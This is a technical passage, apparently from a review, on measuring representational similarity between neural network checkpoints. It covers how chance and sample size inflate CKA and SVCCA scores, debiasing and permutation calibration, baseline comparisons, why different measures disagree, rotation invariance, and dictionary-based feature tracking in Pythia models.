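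### How much chance contributes

Both scores can be well above 0 for unrelated representations. CKA sums squared overlaps, which are never negative, so chance overlaps accumulate instead of cancelling.

A simple case shows how large the effect is. Fill two tables, each with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA's numerator, $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$, adds up $p^2$ squared dot products with an average of $n$ each, so it is about $p^2n$. In $X^\top X$, the $p$ diagonal entries are each about $n$, and the roughly $p^2$ other entries have an average square of $n$. That makes $\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2$ about $pn^2+p^2n$, and the same goes for $Y$. Dividing gives

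$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p^2 n}{pn^2+p^2n} = \frac{p}{n+p}.$$

For CCA, the columns of each table span $p$ of the $n$ available dimensions. A space of that size contains on average $p/n$ of the squared length of an unrelated direction, so the mean squared canonical correlation between unrelated tables is about $p/n$. The mean unsquared correlation, which is closer to what SVCCA reports, is higher and follows from the known distribution of canonical correlations in large random tables.

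| Chance score with 2,048 neurons | 4,096 examples | 40,960 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CKA | 0.33 | 0.048 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.64 | 0.19 |

The peak score that Saphra and Lopez found between two seeds is also 0.64, by coincidence. A score like theirs is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens and retained directions were used to compute it.

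The two tables may also differ in width. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for widths $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p_1p_2}{\sqrt{\left(p_1^2+(n+1)p_1\right)\left(p_2^2+(n+1)p_2\right)}}.$$

With equal widths this becomes $p/(n+p+1)$, matching the calculation above. They compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The approximation rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range.

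Chance also raises the score of representations that really are related. If $c$ is the CKA that unlimited data would give and $h$ is the chance level, then in this simple case the standard estimate is about

$$c + (1-c)\,h.$$

With 2,048 neurons, a true CKA of 0.7 would be measured as 0.8 on 4,096 examples and 0.71 on 40,960. The batch that Diehl Martinez and colleagues used contains about 2 million tokens, so if the tokens were independent, chance would add almost nothing to their scores. Chance is a bigger concern for Usama and Chang, who computed CKA separately for each query, with one row per token, because a short query has far fewer tokens than a layer has neurons.

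### More neurons than examples

CCA fails completely once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, and so does every other score that ignores invertible linear maps. In the theorem by Kornblith and colleagues, $X$ and $Y$ are $n\times p$ tables that both have rank $n$, which requires $p\ge n$. For any such score $s$ and any third table $Z$,

$$s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z).$$

Linear combinations of the columns of $X$ can produce every possible pattern over the $n$ examples, and so can those of $Y$. Some invertible matrix $A$ therefore turns $X$ into $Y$. Applying $A$ must leave the score unchanged, so the score can't distinguish between the two tables. For CCA, every canonical correlation is 1.

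CCA scores become inflated well before this point. Two 2,048-dimensional spaces inside a space of fewer than 4,096 dimensions must share some directions, and each shared direction gives a perfect correlation. SVCCA postpones the problem by discarding components, because the inflation then depends on the number of directions it keeps. The theorem doesn't apply to CKA, because stretching some directions more than others changes the CKA score. CKA can still separate related from unrelated representations when $p$ exceeds $n$, although its chance level is already 0.5 when $p$ equals $n$.

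### Real activations and real text

The random tables spread their variance evenly over all directions, but trained layers don't. When the variances are unequal, the participation ratio replaces $p$ in the formula for CKA's chance level. With 4,096 independent examples, a layer of 2,048 neurons whose participation ratio is 20 has a chance level of 20 / 4,116, or about 0.005. Unequal variances lower the chance level less for CCA, which ignores how much variance a direction carries. If SVCCA kept 500 directions of the same layer, the mean squared correlation by chance would still be about 0.12.

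*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) reports that 10,000 varied images are enough to estimate linear CKA accurately on a dataset the size of ImageNet. At that sample size, unrelated networks with 2,048 equally important directions would have a CKA of 0.17 by chance. The tested models therefore probably had far fewer effective directions. Having fewer effective directions (a lower participation ratio) reduces the chance score, but it can also mean that one outlier dimension determines the CKA.

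The participation ratio also differs between layers and changes during training. With a small sample, chance therefore inflates the scores of some layers and checkpoints more than others. This could produce a false order of convergence even if every layer has the same number of neurons and receives the same text.

Tokens cause the opposite problem because they aren't independent. Tokens from one text share a topic and a style, and neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Suppose 40,960 tokens come from 40 texts. If all the tokens in each text had identical activations, the table would contain only 40 distinct examples, and a participation ratio of 20 would give a chance level of 0.33, compared with 0.0005 if the tokens were independent. Real text is somewhere between these extremes, so the number of texts is worth reporting along with the number of tokens.

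### Similarity that was already in the inputs

Layers near the input inherit some similarity from the inputs themselves, even with random weights, and more data doesn't remove it. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading this inherited similarity can be.

In one experiment, two random image networks were made by adding large random noise to every weight of a pretrained ResNet-18. CKA between the first layers of these two networks was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the pretrained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, even though these two should have much more in common.

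Their remedy, deconfounded CKA, subtracts the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can explain. If $K$ is a layer's Gram matrix and $K^0$ is the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, they compute

$$K - \hat\alpha K^0,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the value that makes the remainder as small as possible. They do the same for the other network, adjust both remainders so that they are valid Gram matrices again, and compute CKA between them. The random pair then scored 0.43 and the pretrained and fine-tuned pair 0.72, which is the order one would expect. They used only 20 images for this illustration, so sample size may have raised the original scores too.

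Cui and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each with a network trained on ImageNet. For each block, they counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, standard CKA identified none of the 50 pairs when the random networks were made by adding noise, and 28% when they were made by shuffling weights. Deconfounded CKA identified all 50 in both cases. From the fifth block onwards, neither version identified more than a few, so deconfounding helps mainly near the input.

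Whether to subtract the similarities between inputs depends on the claim. A layer that passes on those similarities at every checkpoint is stable in an ordinary sense, and the correction would hide that. But that stability isn't evidence that the layer learned something early and kept it. Bottom-up convergence is a claim about learning, so the correction seems appropriate there. It is harder to apply to language models, because how similar two tokens are as inputs depends on how one represents them, and the model's own embeddings change during training.

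The untrained baseline also varies too much between studies to use one study's value in another. The untrained language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* had an average CKA of 0.86 with each other. But Kornblith and colleagues found that trained image networks were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other, even when the trained networks had learned from different datasets.

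Scores also depend on the choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compares 64 image models on 23 datasets. Pairs of models with very high or very low average CKA had similar scores across datasets, while pairs in the middle varied the most, partly because a score close to 0 or 1 has less room to vary. Still, most of the Pythia averages are in the middle of the range, and they come from one batch of text.

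### Debiasing and calibration

Debiased CKA corrects for sample size. Most of the chance agreement comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which contains each input's dot product with itself. These entries are positive in every representation, so two unrelated Gram matrices partly agree because of them. The debiased version sets both diagonals to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and replaces the usual overlap with

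$$S(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The second and third terms centre the data without bringing the diagonal back. The score is $S(X,Y)/\sqrt{S(X,X)\,S(Y,Y)}$. It averages about zero for unrelated representations and can be negative.

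Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on recordings of human brain activity, which often have more columns than rows. They compared the recordings with layers of two image networks given the same pictures. Shuffling the brain responses, so that each picture was paired with the response to another, barely lowered standard CKA. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled and random data, and above zero in some brain areas when the pairs were correct. It also recovered a known pattern in which early visual areas match the lower layers of a network and later areas match the higher ones.

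The debiased scores were small, so a debiased score of 0.2 in one study doesn't necessarily indicate less similarity than a standard score of 0.5 in another.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a correction that works for any similarity score, including SVCCA. The researcher shuffles the rows of one table, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times (200 in their experiments). The cut-off $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the maximum possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

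$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

This roughly reverses the inflation from chance. In the example where a true CKA of 0.7 came out as 0.8, $\tau$ would be close to 0.33, and the calibrated score would be (0.8 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.7.

The correction changed a well-known result. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as AI models become more capable, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models. The evidence included CKA scores that rose with model size. But larger models have wider layers, which raise the agreement expected by chance. The usual procedure also reports the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck. To correct for this second effect, the researchers took the best match in every shuffled comparison too.

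They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models with 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and SVCCA's upward trend disappeared. For scores based only on whether the same inputs are nearest neighbours in both models, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Some of the trend in CKA may be real, since its correlation remained above zero, but most of its strength came from width and depth.

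A checkpoint study that compares each layer only with itself avoids the problem of choosing the best match, but it still has to shuffle correctly. The guarantee assumes that the rows are interchangeable, but tokens from the same text are not. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the texts and makes the chance level look too low. Swapping whole texts of equal length preserves the dependence between tokens.

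Swapping whole texts also keeps every token in its position, so the first token of one text lines up with the first token of another. If an outlier on first tokens produces most of the score, the score will stay high after the swap, and calibration will remove most of the score. The swap would therefore be a way to test for such an outlier with little compute.

Neither debiasing nor shuffling removes similarity inherited from the inputs. Two untrained networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways, so their similarity is far above chance when the rows are paired correctly.

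### How precise is the estimate?

Debiasing corrects the average error but doesn't show how far a single estimate may be from the truth. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no exactly unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They therefore analyse a related quantity, CKD, which is the distance between two centred Gram matrices without CKA's rescaling. Its square does have an unbiased estimator. With $M$ inputs, and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ neurons sampled from the two networks, the variance of that estimator is at most

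$$C\left[\text{CKD}^2\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2\right],\qquad \epsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}.$$

The rate doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have, so it is no worse for photographs than for simple stimuli. The bound also gets tighter as the two representations become more alike. Xiong and colleagues found the predicted pattern in trained image networks and in recordings from monkeys. They recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal.

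That advice is mainly for people who can record only some of the neurons in a brain. Someone comparing checkpoints has every neuron in the layer, so adding more inputs keeps helping. The proof also assumes that the two sets of neurons are independent samples, but two checkpoints contain the same neurons at different times. Because CKD doesn't rescale, it would also register a change if a layer's activations merely grew during training.

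The constant $C$ isn't known precisely, so the bound can't be used to calculate an error bar. Xiong and colleagues suggest bootstrapping instead, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data and measuring how much the result varies. For a language model, the samples would be made up of whole texts. Xiong and colleagues warn that the bootstrap becomes unreliable for CKD when the true distance is close to zero, which is likely for neighbouring checkpoints late in training.

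### Baselines for a checkpoint study

A small error bar doesn't show whether 0.8 is high for a particular layer. Usama and Chang checked their 0.95 cut-off against split-half comparisons under identical instructions, which averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They describe the cut-off as about 300 standard deviations below that average, but these figures give about 16. That is still enough to show that a score below 0.95 isn't noise, but not that the change is large or important. They also checked how their results changed with cut-offs from 0.90 to 0.99. Studies that compare checkpoints need to run their own baseline comparisons.

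| Baseline | What to compare | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | An untrained network with the final checkpoint | Similarity that requires no learning |
| Other seed | The final checkpoints of two runs | The difference between equally trained models |
| Neighbouring checkpoint | Each checkpoint with the next one saved | How fast the layer is still changing |
| Shuffled inputs | A checkpoint with the final one, after swapping texts | Agreement by chance or from token position |

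The final checkpoint is worth comparing with two untrained models, the run's own step 0 and a network with new random weights. If both resemble it equally, the similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture. If step 0 is clearly closer, some of the run's starting weights still affect the final representations.

The seed baseline has to come from the same layer and model size. Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained from different seeds become more alike as they get wider, with CKA approaching 1, and that this happens at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. A fixed cut-off might therefore count wide models and early layers as stable too readily. In the Pythia comparison, a score of 0.8 in a large model and 0.5 in a small one could be equally far below their seed baselines.

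A checkpoint should usually resemble its own final state more than a model trained from another seed does, because the checkpoint and the final state share starting weights and part of their training. Scoring above the seed baseline is therefore only weak evidence of stability. A layer that scores below it differs more from its final state than a separately trained model does, which is more informative.

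High scores between neighbouring checkpoints don't prove that a layer is stable over the long term. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between two distant checkpoints can be as large as the sum of the angles between successive checkpoints. The last 80% of the Pythia run contains about 11 intervals of 10,000 steps. If the layer kept turning in the same direction, every neighbouring pair could have a CKA of 0.998 while the first and last checkpoints of that span scored only 0.8.

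The baselines can change how a score should be interpreted. In an invented example, after 20% of training, two layers each have a CKA of 0.8 with their own final states.

| Layer | Step 0 | Other seed | At 20% of training | Last two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Layer A is barely closer to its final state than it was at the start of training, and another seed's final model is closer to that state than Layer A is. Layer B has covered most of the distance to its final state. With a threshold of 0.8, both layers would count as equally stable.

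Only the other-seed baseline requires a second training run. The others need saved checkpoints or a randomly initialised network, and some extra computation. All the baselines must use the same texts, the same version of CKA or SVCCA and the same variance cut-off as the main curve, because changing any of these can change a score by more than the difference being studied.

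## Why do the measures disagree with one another?

Two measures often give different results for the same pair of layers, and running more baselines doesn't show which one to trust. CKA became popular in large part because of a test on which its results differed sharply from those of older measures.

### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, which they argued should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time. PWCCA did so 11.1% of the time, and SVCCA 9.9% with its usual average correlation or 15.1% with squared correlations. The test left out the output layer, so a random guess among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time.

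Plain CCA scored only 1.4%, well below chance, so it must have systematically given the wrong layers higher similarity scores. Width may be part of the reason. If each row of the table is one image, the first two layers have 16,384 columns (16 filters at 32 × 32 positions), while the last convolutional layers have 2,304. With 50,000 training images, an unrelated layer of 16,384 neurons contains about a third of the squared length of any pattern, compared with 5% for the narrower layers. CCA therefore rates a wide layer as somewhat similar to everything. SVCCA should be less affected because it discards directions, but it didn't recover the layer structure at any cut-off Kornblith and colleagues tried, so width can't be the whole explanation.

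The ranking changed when they repeated the test on transformers. They trained ten translation models from different seeds and compared the models' 12 encoder sublayers on 75,804 tokens, recording activations at four points in each sublayer.

| Where they recorded the activations | Linear CKA | SVCCA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer normalisation | 78.6% | 78.2% | 88.5% |
| After rescaling each neuron | 95.6% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
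| After the attention or feed-forward step | 86.0% | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| After adding the result to the residual stream | 73.6% | 75.9% | 87.0% |

Guessing would give about 8%, so every measure did better than chance. PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points, and even SVCCA beat linear CKA at two. All the layers in these encoders are equally wide, which removes one of CCA's disadvantages.

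The third row is closest to what Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured in the Pythia models with linear CKA. By this test, PWCCA would have been the better choice. But the test evaluates how well a measure distinguishes layers across seeds, while a training curve compares one layer with its own later state, so the ranking may not apply to training curves.

In the residual stream, a nonlinear version of CKA found the right layer 98.1% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the linear version. The nonlinear kernel gives almost no weight to pairs of inputs that are far apart. A few very large directions could therefore have lowered linear CKA's accuracy, though Kornblith and colleagues didn't test this.

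### Broader comparisons

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items). Two tests check whether measured similarity falls as two models differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can group models trained in the same way, such as with the same share of random labels. The last checks whether a measure rates layers as less similar when they are further apart in one network.

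No measure ranked first on all three types of data. CKA ranked first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Procrustes distance was in the top half on all three, and SVCCA didn't stand out. Jaccard similarity, which measures how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations, ranked first on images.

In BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, CKA and SVCCA had nearly the same results on five of ReSi's six tests. They differed on the test of layer order, which checks whether similarity falls as two layers get further apart. CKA's correlation on that test was 0.96 and SVCCA's was 0.64. In a ResNet-18 image classifier, the correlations were 0.87 for CKA and 0.20 for SVCCA. A training curve depends on a similar pattern, in which similarity falls steadily as two checkpoints get further apart in time, but ReSi doesn't test this for checkpoints.

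Preprocessing also affected the scores. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether both tables are first scaled to the same size. On the BERT models with random labels, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86. That gap is much larger than the one between CKA (0.59) and SVCCA (0.64). Apart from the test on layer order, all these results come from the last hidden layer of classifiers.

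Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested which similarity measures agree with behaviour. They took 19 image models, some untrained, and trained a linear classifier on each model's activations for each of 20 datasets. They then checked whether models with similar representations led to similar classifier decisions.

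| Measure | Correlation with similarity in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity (predicting one layer from the other) | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

SVCCA was not among the eight measures tested. Different measures of behaviour had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another, compared with 0.58 for the measures of representation. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the measures of representation rather than the models, since the measures of behaviour agreed fairly well.

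Procrustes distance and CKA also took the top two places in Ding and colleagues' benchmark, with Procrustes distance slightly ahead on average. But some of the agreement with behaviour probably comes from the easy distinction between trained and untrained models, which behave very differently. Procrustes distance separates these two groups far better than CCA does. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore finer differences, such as those between seeds.

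In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), CKA, Procrustes distance and representational similarity analysis ranked a set of representations in roughly the same order, but their agreement fell markedly when the control cases were left out and only 16 representations remained. Most checkpoints in a training run differ from each other less than a trained model differs from an untrained one. We should therefore expect the measures to all show a large difference between step 0 and the final model, but to agree much less about step 30,000.

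### What each measure counts

Much of the disagreement comes from how strongly each measure weights a direction's variance. Suppose two checkpoints have the same variances $\lambda_i$, and each principal component either matches its counterpart perfectly ($m_i=1$) or is unrelated to anything in the other table ($m_i=0$). Three of the scores then have the same form:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,\lambda_i^{\,a}}{\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,a}}.$$

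The measures disagree because they give different weight to high-variance directions. Each weights a direction by its variance raised to a power $a$. CKA has $a=2$, and Procrustes similarity, $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*/(\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F)$, has $a=1$. Mean CCA has $a=0$, so it weights all directions equally, and SVCCA does the same with the directions that survive its cut-off. Suppose the largest of 100 directions holds half the variance and the others share the rest equally. If training keeps the largest direction and replaces the others with unrelated ones, CKA is 0.99, Procrustes similarity is 0.50 and SVCCA is 0.01. The three would agree if the large and small directions had changed to the same extent.

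This helps to explain the results of the layer-matching test. In the last hidden layer of their convolutional networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained from different seeds shared only about 10 of 64 dimensions, mostly those with the largest variance. Even if those 10 matched perfectly, they would add only 10/64, about 0.16, to the mean CCA score. The other 54 directions add mostly noise to that score, which makes it hard to identify the matching layer, whereas CKA gives them very little weight.

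*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that when linear CKA is close enough to 1, Procrustes similarity must be high and one layer must be a good linear predictor of the other. The reverse doesn't hold, because one layer can be a good linear predictor of the other even when CKA is low. CKA may also need to be very close to 1 before Procrustes similarity is high. In the example with 100 directions, Procrustes similarity is still only 0.50 when CKA is 0.99.

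The measures also differ in which changes they ignore. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) arranges them by how freely they can transform one representation to fit the other. Some can only pair up neurons, Procrustes distance can rotate the whole space, and linear predictivity can use any linear map. A more flexible measure finds matches more easily, sometimes too easily. For example, Bo and colleagues note that trained networks can score highly at predicting the activations of untrained ones.

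In the transformers, CCA's broad invariance discarded useful information. Its accuracy was 85.3% both before and after the step that rescales each neuron, because rescaling can't affect CCA. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.6% at the same step. The scales that these models had learned were evidently consistent across seeds and helped to identify the layer.

### Measures that look only at near neighbours

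Some newer proposals try to reduce the influence of large distances. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, keep CKA's general approach but replace its kernel. Their method, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), compares each input only with its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\ \text{for the } k \text{ nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise.}$$

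Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two inputs and $\rho_i$ is the distance from input $i$ to its closest neighbour. The method sets $\sigma_i$ so that every row of the matrix has the same sum.

Because each row in MKA has a fixed total, no single input can dominate the score. If one input out of 10,000 moves far away, only its own row and the rows of inputs that had counted it as a neighbour change, whereas linear CKA can fall almost to 0. In tests on artificial data, Islam and colleagues moved two clusters of points further apart and found that CKA fell while MKA stayed high. In a ResNet-50, the blocks of similar layers that CKA shows were fainter under MKA and absent in the later layers.

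On the ReSi tests, MKA did best on images and about as well as other neighbour-based measures on graphs, but CKA did best on text. A simpler variant, ordinary CKA restricted to near neighbours, often matched or beat MKA. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring distant pairs rather than from the formula used for near ones.

MKA can also miss changes because it ignores distant pairs. If training pushes two well-separated classes further apart, every image can keep the same neighbours, and MKA will barely change even though the layer now separates the classes more clearly. Whether the layer should count as stable in this case depends on the claim being made about it.

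*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes other indices that compare only the rankings of distances, not their sizes, for example which of two inputs is closer to a third. Like CKA and MKA, they start from how the inputs are arranged relative to one another, which doesn't change when the whole layer is rotated.

### When a layer rotates

When we compare checkpoints, this shared blind spot may matter more than the choice between CKA and SVCCA. In the example with four pictures, the layer's first neuron separates cats from dogs and the second separates indoors from outdoors. Suppose that further training rotates the layer's activations by 90 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$, and that the next layer's weights rotate to match.

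| Picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Cat outdoors | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |
| Dog indoors | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| Dog outdoors | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) |

The network's output is the same as before. CKA and SVCCA are both exactly 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0. But a positive first neuron, which meant "cat" at the earlier checkpoint, now means "outdoors", so someone using the old rule would be right about only two of the four pictures. The information about cats is still in the layer, but along a different direction.

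Ignoring rotations is reasonable if the question is what information the layer contains. But Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that it makes no sense when the axes have fixed meanings, as in word embeddings with an axis running from "bright" to "dark". A probe or feature direction saved from an earlier checkpoint also gives the axes a fixed meaning.

There is some evidence that real layers rotate during training. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested a sparse autoencoder on two checkpoints of Pythia 70M, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. In layer 3, it explained 91% of the variance at the checkpoint it was trained on, a score of 0.91. At the other checkpoint it scored −0.86, which is worse than always predicting the average activation.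 After a single fitted rotation, the score rose to 0.73.

So a rotation accounts for much but not all of the failure. The size of the fitted rotation implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between each neuron's axis and the same axis after the rotation, whereas it would be about 0 for two unrelated seeds. That average counts all 512 directions equally, including those with so little variance that the data hardly determine the best rotation. McCann tested only one layer of one small model and didn't report CKA for the pair. Without any rotation, the autoencoder still explained 90–95% of the variance between two later checkpoints in a two-layer toy model.

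### Using the neurons that checkpoints share

Rotation-invariant measures make sense for comparing two networks trained from different seeds, because neurons in one don't correspond to neurons in the other. Checkpoints of a single run share their neurons, so researchers could compare them neuron by neuron, but a rotation-invariant measure discards that correspondence.

The simplest direct comparison is the cosine between an input's activations at the two checkpoints, averaged over inputs. In the example with four pictures, it falls from 1 to 0. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses this cosine alongside CKA to compare clean and corrupted satellite data, because all the points can move while their relative arrangement stays the same. As with CKA, it is best to centre the activations first.

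Direct comparisons sometimes support the usual claim that fine-tuning barely changes the lower layers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares a language model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. It measures how far each example's activations moved and how far a direction that separates reasoning from factual recall turned. By both measures, the early layers changed little and the middle and late layers changed much more, so a hidden rotation can't explain the early layers' apparent stability.

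*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) also compares individual activations directly, and adds CKA to check whether their arrangement lasts. The layers nearest the input were the least stable. In an image network that learned a series of tasks, CKA for the first stage was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints. Learning tasks in sequence differs from ordinary training, but the result shows that layers near the input aren't always stable.

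A low direct cosine is also ambiguous, because later layers may have compensated for the whole change. Comparing the direct distance between two activation tables with their Procrustes distance helps to show whether this happened. For the four pictures, the direct distance is 8.9 and the Procrustes distance is 0, so the entire change is a rotation. If the Procrustes distance were also 8.9, rotation would explain none of the change.

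### What agreement and disagreement allow one to say

The examples so far produce quite different patterns of scores. The direct cosine in this table treats each activation matrix as one long list of numbers and does not adjust for rotation.

| Change between checkpoints | CKA | Procrustes similarity | SVCCA | Direct cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training replaces all but the largest of 100 directions | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
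| One of 100 equal directions grows to 100 times its variance | 0.20 | 0.77 | about 1 | 0.77 |
| The layer with four pictures turns by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If CKA and SVCCA are both close to 1, we can conclude that the layer has kept its large directions and most of the smaller ones above the cut-off, up to a rotation. Either score alone supports a much weaker conclusion. Adding Procrustes distance to a CKA score extremely close to 1 contributes little, because such a score already implies that the Procrustes distance is small. Measures that are unaffected by rotation provide no evidence that a feature still has the same direction, even if many of them agree.

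Low scores on both CKA and SVCCA are also informative. A new outlier alone can lower CKA, and noise in small directions alone can lower SVCCA, but neither readily explains both low scores.

Disagreement between the measures often indicates what kind of change took place. High CKA with low SVCCA suggests that the high-variance directions have settled while many low-variance ones are still changing. If the two measures also disagree about the order in which layers converge, a bottom-up order found with CKA applies only to the high-variance directions. Extending it to whole layers would require testing how the network uses the low-variance directions and finding that they don't matter.

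## What happens to individual features while the scores are high?

A similarity score can stay high while many of the features a layer detects appear or disappear. To check for this, researchers split the layer's activations into individual features, such as whether a token is a plural noun, and track them across checkpoints.

### How a dictionary splits up a layer

Networks seem to represent many more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few features are active on any one input. But the features' directions must overlap, since a layer of 768 neurons can have at most 768 directions at right angles to each other. A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions, chosen so that adding up a few of them roughly reproduces any activation.

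The sparse autoencoder that McCann applied to two Pythia checkpoints learns such a dictionary. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ it computes

$$\mathbf{f}=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list $\mathbf{f}$ contains the strength of every feature, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, which keeps most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ at zero.

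Two autoencoders trained on two checkpoints produce separate lists, with no indication of which entries correspond. A crosscoder learns one list for several checkpoints. It computes a single shared $\mathbf{f}$ from all their activations, then reconstructs each checkpoint $t$ with its own directions:

$$\mathbf{f}=\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t W^t_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}^t+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^t=W^t_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}^t_{\text{dec}}.$$

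If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks the feature's column for that checkpoint towards zero. The column's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint, and its angle shows whether the feature's direction has changed.

### The closest comparison with CKA

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary from a model's own activations. They go through a text and try to rebuild each token's activation from the entries collected so far. If the error exceeds a threshold, that activation becomes a new entry, labelled with its text and token. To compare two dictionaries, they divide the number of labels found in both by the number found in either.

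They did this for Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, comparing each layer at every 10,000th step with the same layer at the last checkpoint. The first two layers reached a score of 1 in the last third of training, after about step 95,000. No other layer converged, and just before the end of training each successive layer had a lower score.

The order agrees with the CKA results of Diehl Martinez and colleagues on the same family of models. The timing looks very different, since they reported that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilise within the first 20% of training, but the two studies differ in several ways.

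| | CKA study | ITDA study |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | What each attention or MLP component adds | The residual stream after each layer |
| Largest model | 2.8 billion parameters | 410 million parameters |
| What a score of 1 requires | Proportional Gram matrices | The same entries in both dictionaries |

Model size could explain much of the disagreement, because the small models also converged slowly by CKA. The choice of activations also affects the order. In the residual stream, a change near the input tends to show up in every layer above it, so a bottom-up order is partly automatic.

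The overlap score also has an unusual scale. Separately trained copies of GPT-2 scored 0.56 to 0.59 when Leask and colleagues pooled the dictionaries of all layers, and copies of two different sizes scored 0.46 to 0.47. For dictionaries of equal length, 0.46 means that they share about 63% of their entries. A dictionary that kept every entry but doubled in length would score only 0.5. Some tokens are probably hard to rebuild in any model, so part of the overlap comes from the text. But small changes could also lower the score a lot, because an activation just below the threshold at one checkpoint can be just above it at the next, which also affects later entries.

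In the overlap score's favour, it identified the matching layer in another copy of GPT-2 small 88% of the time, compared with 69% for linear CKA and 50% for SVCCA. But like the earlier layer-matching tests, this test compares models trained from different seeds, not checkpoints from the same training run. Computing CKA on the same residual-stream activations would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

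### Features over a whole training run

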